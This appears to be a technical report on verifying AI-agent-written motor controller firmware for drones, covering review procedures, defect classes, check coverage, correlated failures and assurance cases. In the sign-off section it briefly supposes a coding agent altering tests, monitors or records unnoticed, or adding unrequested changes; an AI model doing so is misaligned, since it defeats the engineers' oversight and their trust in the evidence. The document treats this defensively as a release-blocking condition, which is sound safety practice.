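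The Linux Foundation allows AI-written contributions to its projects if the tool's terms don't conflict with the project's licence and the contributor has permission to use any third-party material in the output. Its projects include Zephyr and, through the Dronecode Foundation, PX4. Each project can add stricter rules. The policy does not bind ArduPilot, which is outside the Linux Foundation.

These rules mainly settle ownership and responsibility. A company that builds a drone on Zephyr or PX4 still has to decide whether the version it uses is safe with its own motors, settings and changes.

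### What readers tend to miss

Rare timing faults are almost invisible in source code. The line that clears a telemetry flag looks harmless, but it doesn't show that an interrupt can come between the load and the store. A reader also can't see that 14 cache misses will make the current loop late. DO-178C requires a source code review to cover execution time, stack use and interrupt conflicts, so the review has to include measurements and analysis.

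Even experts overlook arithmetic limits. In 2006, Joshua Bloch reported that the binary search he wrote for Java's standard library had contained an overflow bug for about nine years. The code added two list positions before halving the sum, and in a very long list the sum exceeded the 32-bit limit. A well-known textbook version had the same bug, although its author had proved the algorithm correct for numbers of unlimited size.

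A wrong constant is hardest to notice when it is the number the reviewer expects. One pass of the current loop lasts 8,500 clock cycles, so a reviewer who sees that number in the timer set-up will probably accept it. But motor controllers often use a mode in which the timer counts up and then back down. In that mode, 8,500 gives a period of 100 µs, and a current loop that starts once per period runs at half the intended rate, an error that an oscilloscope shows in seconds. The correct value is 4,250.

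Missing code is easy to overlook. A function that reads the gyroscope and converts the units correctly looks complete, even if it never checks the age of the reading. Before opening the file, the reviewer therefore lists what requirement R4 needs (a check for a new reading, a counter, a limit of 20, outputs off and a fault report) and then looks for each item in the code.

### A sign-off procedure for the motor controller

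The team first freezes the binary and records its checksum. Two reviewers who did not direct the agent then divide the code by risk. The line counts are illustrative.

| Part | Lines | How to review it |
|---|---|---|
| Register addresses, scaling factors and limits | 150 | In full, against the data sheets |
| Set-up of pins, timer, converter, comparator and watchdog | 200 | In full, against the data sheets |
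| Current and speed loops | 200 | In full, against the equations in the stability proof |
| Arming, fault detection and safe states | 200 | In full, against the requirements |
| Data shared with interrupts | 50 | In full, against the list from the race analysis |
| Telemetry | 700 | Only where it disables interrupts, takes locks or writes shared data |
| Chip supplier's library | 10,000 | Compare with the supplier's original, and read every change and setting |
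| Tests and proofs | 1,500 | Expected values, assumptions and suppressed warnings |

Each reviewer reads the first five parts separately, in sessions of about an hour, and starts at a different file so that the same one doesn't always come last. Reading separately also gives a rough estimate of what remains. If one reviewer finds *a* defects, the other finds *b*, and *m* are on both lists, the estimated total is

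$$N \approx \frac{a\,b}{m}$$

If one reviewer finds 6 defects, the other finds 5, and 3 are on both lists, the estimated total is 6 × 5 / 3 = 10. The reviewers have found 8 different defects, so about 2 remain. The formula assumes that the reviewers work independently and that all defects are equally easy to find. The estimate leaves out any race condition that neither reviewer would ever notice, so the true number is probably higher. If the lists have no defects in common, the formula gives no estimate, and a third person should read the code.

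Seeding the code with a few bugs from the ten defect classes can test the reviewers too. A reviewer who finds only one in five of them needs more time, better data sheets or a smaller share of the code.

Once the defects are fixed and the affected checks repeated on the new binary, the signer meets the reviewers and testers and asks questions that a summary would not answer:

- Which test fails if the sign of the current error is reversed, and has anyone tried it?
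- On which binary did you measure the 20 µs, and under what load?
- Which runs did you discard, and why?
- What do the motor pins do between power-on and the first valid reading?
- Which assumption would do the most harm if it were wrong, and who measured it?
- What did the agent add or change that nobody asked for?

The signer should refuse if any of the following is true:

- The checksum of the binary differs from the one in the test records.
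- A requirement has no test, or its only test relies on values that the controller reports about itself.
- A failure has no explanation, even if it happened only once.
- No person on the team can explain what a function in the first five parts does and why.
- The agent could have changed the tests, the monitor or the records without anyone noticing.
- The reviewers read the critical code much faster than 200 lines an hour.

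A signer who refuses should name the missing evidence so the team knows what to do next. The signer also needs the authority to refuse when a delivery date is close, and should not report to the person who promised that date.

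## Deciding on release: which defects escape which checks

No single check finds every kind of defect, so a signer needs to know which defects could have passed all of them. The table below shows how well each of six checks finds the ten defect classes. "Usually" means the check should find most defects of that class if done as described earlier. "Sometimes" means the result depends on the condition given. Entries marked (M) rest at least partly on measurement, and the others rest on engineering argument. A runtime monitor works only after release, so a catch in its column means it limits the harm.

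| Defect class | Source-code proof | Control-law proof | Timing and race analysis | HIL testing | Runtime monitor | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Wrong register | Missed: the data sheet is not in the code | Missed: no registers in the equations | Missed: takes the same time | Usually (M): the wrong output changes | Sometimes: if the current rises too far | Sometimes: needs the data sheet |
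| 2. Reversed sign | Sometimes: needs a contract on direction | Sometimes: if someone compares code and equations | Missed: takes the same time | Usually (M): the current runs away | Sometimes: the comparator trips | Sometimes: easy to read past |
| 3. Wrong scaling | Sometimes: needs a contract on the conversion | Sometimes: if someone recalculates the gain | Missed: takes the same time | Usually (M): the simulator has the true value | Sometimes: large errors only | Sometimes: needs the data sheet |
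| 4. Overflow or wind-up | Usually: covers every input | Sometimes: wind-up only | Missed: takes the same time | Sometimes: needs a long-lasting error | Sometimes: caps the current | Sometimes: the sum looks harmless |
| 5. Stale data | Sometimes: needs a contract on age | Missed: assumes fresh readings | Missed: old data costs no time | Usually: the tester withholds readings | Sometimes: needs an age check | Sometimes: missing code is hard to spot |
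| 6. Missed deadline | Missed: no clock | Missed: takes the delay as given | Usually (M): finds the slowest case | Sometimes: slow passes can be rare | Sometimes: the watchdog detects stalls only | Sometimes: print calls show, cache misses don't |
| 7. Data race | Sometimes: if the tool models interrupts | Missed: no interrupts | Usually (M): forces the interrupt | Sometimes: needs lucky timing | Sometimes: if a limit breaks | Sometimes: needs the list of shared variables |
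| 8. Wrong fault response | Sometimes: needs a formal requirement | Missed: covers normal operation | Missed: takes the same time | Usually: injects the fault in the flight state | Missed: a stopped motor breaks no limit | Sometimes: compares with R4 to R7 |
| 9. Missing requirement | Missed: proves only what someone wrote | Missed: starts from stated limits | Missed: starts from stated deadlines | Sometimes: if someone watches the machine | Sometimes: if another limit happens to apply | Sometimes: if the reader knows the machine |
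| 10. Slow-onset fault | Sometimes: unsigned counters may legally wrap | Missed: no counters in the equations | Missed: every pass is on time | Sometimes: if the tester presets the counters | Sometimes: needs its own clock | Sometimes: needs a list of counters |

Each of the first eight defect classes has only one check that usually catches it, and the last two have no reliable check. For five of the first eight, the one check is HIL testing, so a team without an HIL bench has to find those defects some other way, mostly in slow, cautious first runs.

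The measurements behind the (M) entries are indirect. For the first three classes, they come from EmbedGym, where Zhao and colleagues let agents change the inputs of emulated hardware. Of the attempts that had failed with only compiler messages, 83% passed with this added ability when the task had an analogue input, such as a current sensor, and 64% passed when the part sent its readings over a data bus. These figures count repairs in an emulator, not defects detected on a motor bench. For races, the measurement is the detection rate He and colleagues reported for their system. The review column has no (M) entries because the measured rate for human readers covers all defects together.

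How often each class of defect occurs also matters. Nogueira and Vieira (2026), in *Unreliable in Practice?*, examined 86,726 faulty programs from seven models and found that the code often left out basic input validation or memory-safety checks. This favours source-code analysis, which is good at finding the resulting overflows. But the collection contains only programs that failed to compile or failed when run, so it can't show how common less visible defects are.

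### Three defects in the motor controller

Suppose the agent computes the current error as measured minus wanted, in the loop with a gain of 0.5 V/A. The proof that the integrator cannot overflow still succeeds. In the simplified motor model used earlier, the error now follows

$$e_{k+1} = e_k + 0.25\,e_{k-1}$$

and soon grows by about 21% per pass. A request for 1 A drives the current past −28 A within 19 passes, or just under a millisecond. The first test in simulation therefore catches the defect, unless the agent also wrote the simulated motor and reversed the sign there too. Then the two mistakes cancel, and the next chance comes when an engineer compares the compiled controller with the equations of the stability proof. The HIL bench and the first run at 3 A would follow. A reversed sign in the braking logic is harder to find, because R1 to R8 don't mention braking and possibly no test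 brakes the motor.

The data race occurs in a line of the telemetry task that can erase the comparator's record of an overcurrent, with a chance of 1 in 850,000 per fault. Ordinary simulation misses it because it has no interrupts, and the source-code proof misses it because it assumes that no interrupt occurs at the wrong moment. The race analysis is the first check to catch it, when an engineer lists the variables that an interrupt shares with other code. If the team skips that step, bench testing will probably miss the race too. Injecting 10,000 overcurrents at ten seconds each takes 28 hours and has about a 1% chance of triggering it, and a 50% chance would take 68 days. If the race erased a record in service, the comparator would switch the outputs off again as soon as the current rose, and the second record would almost certainly survive. The log would then show one ordinary overcurrent,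 so nobody would learn of the race.

The third defect is a missing requirement for a propeller that jams in long grass at take-off. The speed loop raises its current command, say up to 25 A, and the current loop delivers it. That is within R1 and satisfies R2. R6 reduces the current in a hot motor, but only in flight. With an assumed winding resistance of 0.1 Ω, 25 A produces 62.5 W of heat, which warms 30 g of copper by 5.4 °C per second. After half a minute the winding reaches 180 °C, about the limit of common insulation, even though the controller meets all eight requirements.

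Code with this defect passes every proof and scripted test. It also passes a bench test with a jammed propeller, unless someone looks at the winding temperature and questions whether it should be that high. A reviewer who has flown drones from a field might think to do so. Otherwise the defect goes unnoticed until a motor burns. A second AI reader can't be relied on to catch it. In the study by Sion and April, verifiers working from a specification often flagged vague wording, such as whether "case-insensitive" covers letters outside the basic alphabet. None flagged the question of whether an administrator may read every user's documents, which is the paper's own example of an open question.

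A race that slips through differs in kind from the other two defects. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) explains that it is a weakness of the evaluation, which better tests or a sound proof can in principle remove. A missing requirement is a gap between what people want and what they wrote down, and a missing physical effect is a gap between the model and the world. More checks against the same documents won't close either gap. The paper makes an exception for narrow, fixed tasks, such as a circuit whose only requirement is to add two 8-bit numbers correctly, but controlling a drone's motors isn't such a task.

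### Why miss rates do not multiply

If four checks each miss 10% of defects and fail independently, the share that escapes all four is

$$0.1^4 = 0.0001$$

or 1 in 10,000. Now suppose that 2% of defects come from a wrong requirement that all four checks rely on. Those all escape, and the share becomes

$$0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.0001 \approx 0.0201$$

That is about 1 in 50, or 200 times as many. A fifth check of the same kind would lower the figure only from 2.010% to 2.001%, while halving the number of wrong requirements would lower it to 1.01%.

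Checks also fail together without any shared mistake, because some defects are hard for all of them. Suppose each check misses 2.5% of the easier defects, which make up four fifths of the total, and 40% of the rest. Each still misses 10% on average, but the share that escapes all four is

$$0.8 \times 0.025^4 + 0.2 \times 0.4^4 \approx 0.0051$$

or 51 times the independent figure, and nearly all of it consists of hard defects. Eckhardt and Lee made a related argument about separately written programs, which Ron and colleagues cite in their repeat of the 1986 experiment.

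*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI-written programs fail the same tests, using twelve models and 224 contest problems. If one program fails 6 of 30 tests and another fails 5, chance alone would give them one shared failure on average. On ordinary inputs, 66% of the pairs shared significantly more failures than chance would give, and on edge cases 72% did. Voting among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement expected if they failed independently, and 27% when all three came from one model. Changing the prompt made almost no difference.

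The study covered mostly small or older models and tested programs, not reviewers, but it is still a reason not to count three AI reviews as three independent checks. When choosing the next check, a team should consider where each option gets its information, because another reader of the requirements document usually can't find the errors in it that a data sheet, an oscilloscope or a pilot can reveal.

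### How much checking is enough

The right amount depends on who can get hurt. The packages below are a judgement, not a standard.

| | Hobby drone in a cage | Commercial drone or industrial drive | Certified aircraft or vehicle function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | One page on current, arming and lost signal | R1 to R8, with a named person for each trade-off | Full hazard assessment, traced to code and tests |
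| Tests | A model writes them from the page in a fresh conversation | Separate author, hidden tests, seeded bugs | Independent people, coverage set by the safety level |
| Source code | Compiler warnings and a free analyser | Sound analyser, proofs for the critical loops | Everything the standard requires |
| Control law | Recalculate the gain with the delay | Proof for a range of inductances | The same, carried into the code |
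| Timing | Pin measurement under load | Response times, race analysis, 24-hour trace | The same, plus a static bound |
| Bench | Simulation, then a current-limited supply | HIL with fault injection and long runs | HIL, then tests of the whole vehicle |
| Protection | Comparator, kill switch and the cage | Comparator, watchdog, separate monitor | What the safety assessment requires, on separate hardware |
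| Decision | The builder, with a written list | Two reviewers and a signer | Independent assessor and regulator |

The package in the first column is justified only while the drone stays in the cage. The industrial drive in the second column is often the easier case. If its safe state is off, a simple trip can handle most faults, whereas a drone has to stay in the air.

*Generation and Verification* (2026) describes a coding assistant used on C and C++ projects at the automotive supplier AUMOVIO. Safety-critical code there needs a review, a link to a requirement and a check before it enters the project. In the pilot, developers used the assistant's checking tool more than any other, including on their own older code. A proof of such code is only one part of certification. *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* (2026) lists other requirements, including evidence about the process, qualified tools,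 validated requirements, independence and version control.

When money is short, the first checks to drop are those that repeat another check with the same information, such as a third AI review against the same requirements. Next are proofs and mutation tests for code that cannot affect the motor. Sion and April make a similar distinction, asking for tests that catch every seeded fault in access control but accepting a few examples for a formatting tool. After that, the team can reduce testing by cutting features, such as a calibration mode.

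Some things should stay in every package:

- a written limit for each known hazard
- tests that the builder did not write
- a timing measurement of the final binary under load
- a current cut-off and a kill switch that work with the processor halted
- first runs in small steps
- a person who is free to refuse

A team that can't do these checks should restrict the operation, for example by flying lower, less often or only over empty ground. This reduces the harm from every class of defect, including missing requirements.

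### When the agent changes the code

In *Assurance Envelopes for Autonomous Coding Agents*, Goswami (2026) asks which earlier evidence a team must restore after a change. Each piece of evidence applies only to one exact program in one context, which includes the compiler and its options, the libraries and the runtime. The method combines individual results, searching for the set that takes the least effort to obtain while still establishing every required property.

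Some properties depend on several blocks together. In the motor controller, R1 holds after a fault only if the comparator switches the outputs off in time and the current loop doesn't switch them back on, so testing the comparator alone is not enough. When Goswami deliberately ignored such combinations, the search accepted inadequate evidence in 135 of 267 constructed cases. Sometimes no existing evidence is enough and the team has to run a new check, which can also happen when a requirement is added. In a version of the game Pong, a new rule required at least 0.5 of the ball's speed to be horizontal. The actual fraction was only 0.481, yet all 21 older tests still passed. Goswami takes the list of required properties as given, so a person still has to work out what a change could affect.

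| Change | What still holds | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild gives an identical binary | Everything | Nothing |
| Telemetry text | Control-law proof, hazard decisions | All automatic tests and proofs, timing, stack and race checks, a short bench run, review of the difference |
| Gain, scaling or cycle time | Hazard decisions | The above, plus the control-law proof, the full bench programme and the first runs |
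| A requirement | Evidence for unrelated requirements | Tests, proofs and monitor limits that use it, even if the code stays the same |
| Agent regenerates the controller | Requirements, hidden tests, tests of a separate monitor | Everything else, as for new code |
| New motor, chip or compiler | Hazard decisions, after a fresh look | Everything that depends on the part |

Any new binary needs a new sign-off. Regenerating code is risky because a model that solved a task once may not solve it again, as repeated attempts in EmbedGym showed.

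### Tying evidence to the exact binary

*From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (Koch, 2026) proposes rules for when evidence counts towards a release. Each record includes digests (checksums that are impractical to forge) of the firmware image and the frozen requirements, and the evidence doesn't count if either digest doesn't match. Each kind of evidence can support only certain claims, so a unit test can't show that a person gave approval, and an AI review can't show that a separate organisation was involved. A single failed result blocks a claim even if other results support it. Koch also requires a final check immediately before anyone loads the firmware onto the device. The proposal is a design with reference code, and Koch does not claim that it works better in production.

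For the motor controller, the team builds the firmware twice on different computers and compares the files. If they differ, the cause is often a build date inside the program, which the team should remove. At the start of every run, the test bench reads the firmware digest from the device and records it. The stored settings need a separate digest because the sensor offset and current limits are outside the binary, and a wrong current limit can burn a motor even if the firmware passed every test.

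The records must also distinguish a failed test from one that never ran properly. Sion and April's test program called every test without its arguments, so 282 valid tests failed on all code, including the correct reference version. An automatic release gate using the most thorough set of tests would have blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 runs. With the tests run properly, it would still have done so in 8 of the 15, so Sion and April leave the decision to a person who can see the disputed tests.

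### The assurance case

An assurance case is a document that connects a claim about a system to evidence through an explicit argument. When the claim concerns safety, engineers call it a safety case. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and engineers maintain them from the start of development until the system goes out of service. An entry for R1 could look like this:

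| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | With this binary and these settings, every winding current stays within 30 A. |
| Argument | The comparator trips at 27 A without the processor, the current rises at most 2.4 A more, and the firmware cannot switch the outputs back on. |
| Evidence | Oscilloscope record of the 5 µs delay, inductance measured up to 30 A, race analysis of the fault flag |
| Assumptions | Supply of 24 V, inductance of at least 50 µH, current sensor reads at most 2% low |
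| Not verified | A short circuit in the motor cable |
| Expires with | A new binary, setting, motor or sensor |

The closest published template for AI-written code is Sion and April's. Before the code is written, a person approves a "verification contract" that lists the guarantees, the evidence needed and the open questions for each requirement. An assurance report then marks each requirement as verified, partially verified, violated or not verified, and gives no overall score. In the printed example, the release is blocked because retrying a payment after a timeout created two transactions. Both documents are illustrations, and Sion and April did not test whether they lead to better decisions.

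*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains a worked safety case for a fictional robot company. Its top claim is that the company's coding agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. The case also lists "defeaters", facts that would undo a claim. It covers the agent rather than a particular program, and it supports a decision to fund further work, not to deploy. As of early December 2026, no complete public assurance case for AI-written motor or flight firmware appears to exist.

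An agent can draft the document, but *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (2026) warns that generated assurance cases can look well structured yet lack links to critical evidence. The signer should pick several entries, open the files they cite and compare the digests.

The case also needs updating when a failure in service proves it wrong. If a drone burns out a motor in long grass, Krentsel and colleagues' procedure starts with preserving the evidence, here the motor, the log and the settings. The team then decides whether the fault lies in the code, the requirements, the model, the tests or the protection. For this failure, it would add a ninth requirement, perhaps that the controller must switch off if the motor draws more than 10 A for a second on the ground without turning. It would also add a jammed propeller to the bench tests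 and repeat the affected checks. The new firmware should go to a few drones first, with a condition for stopping the release and a tested way to restore the old version.
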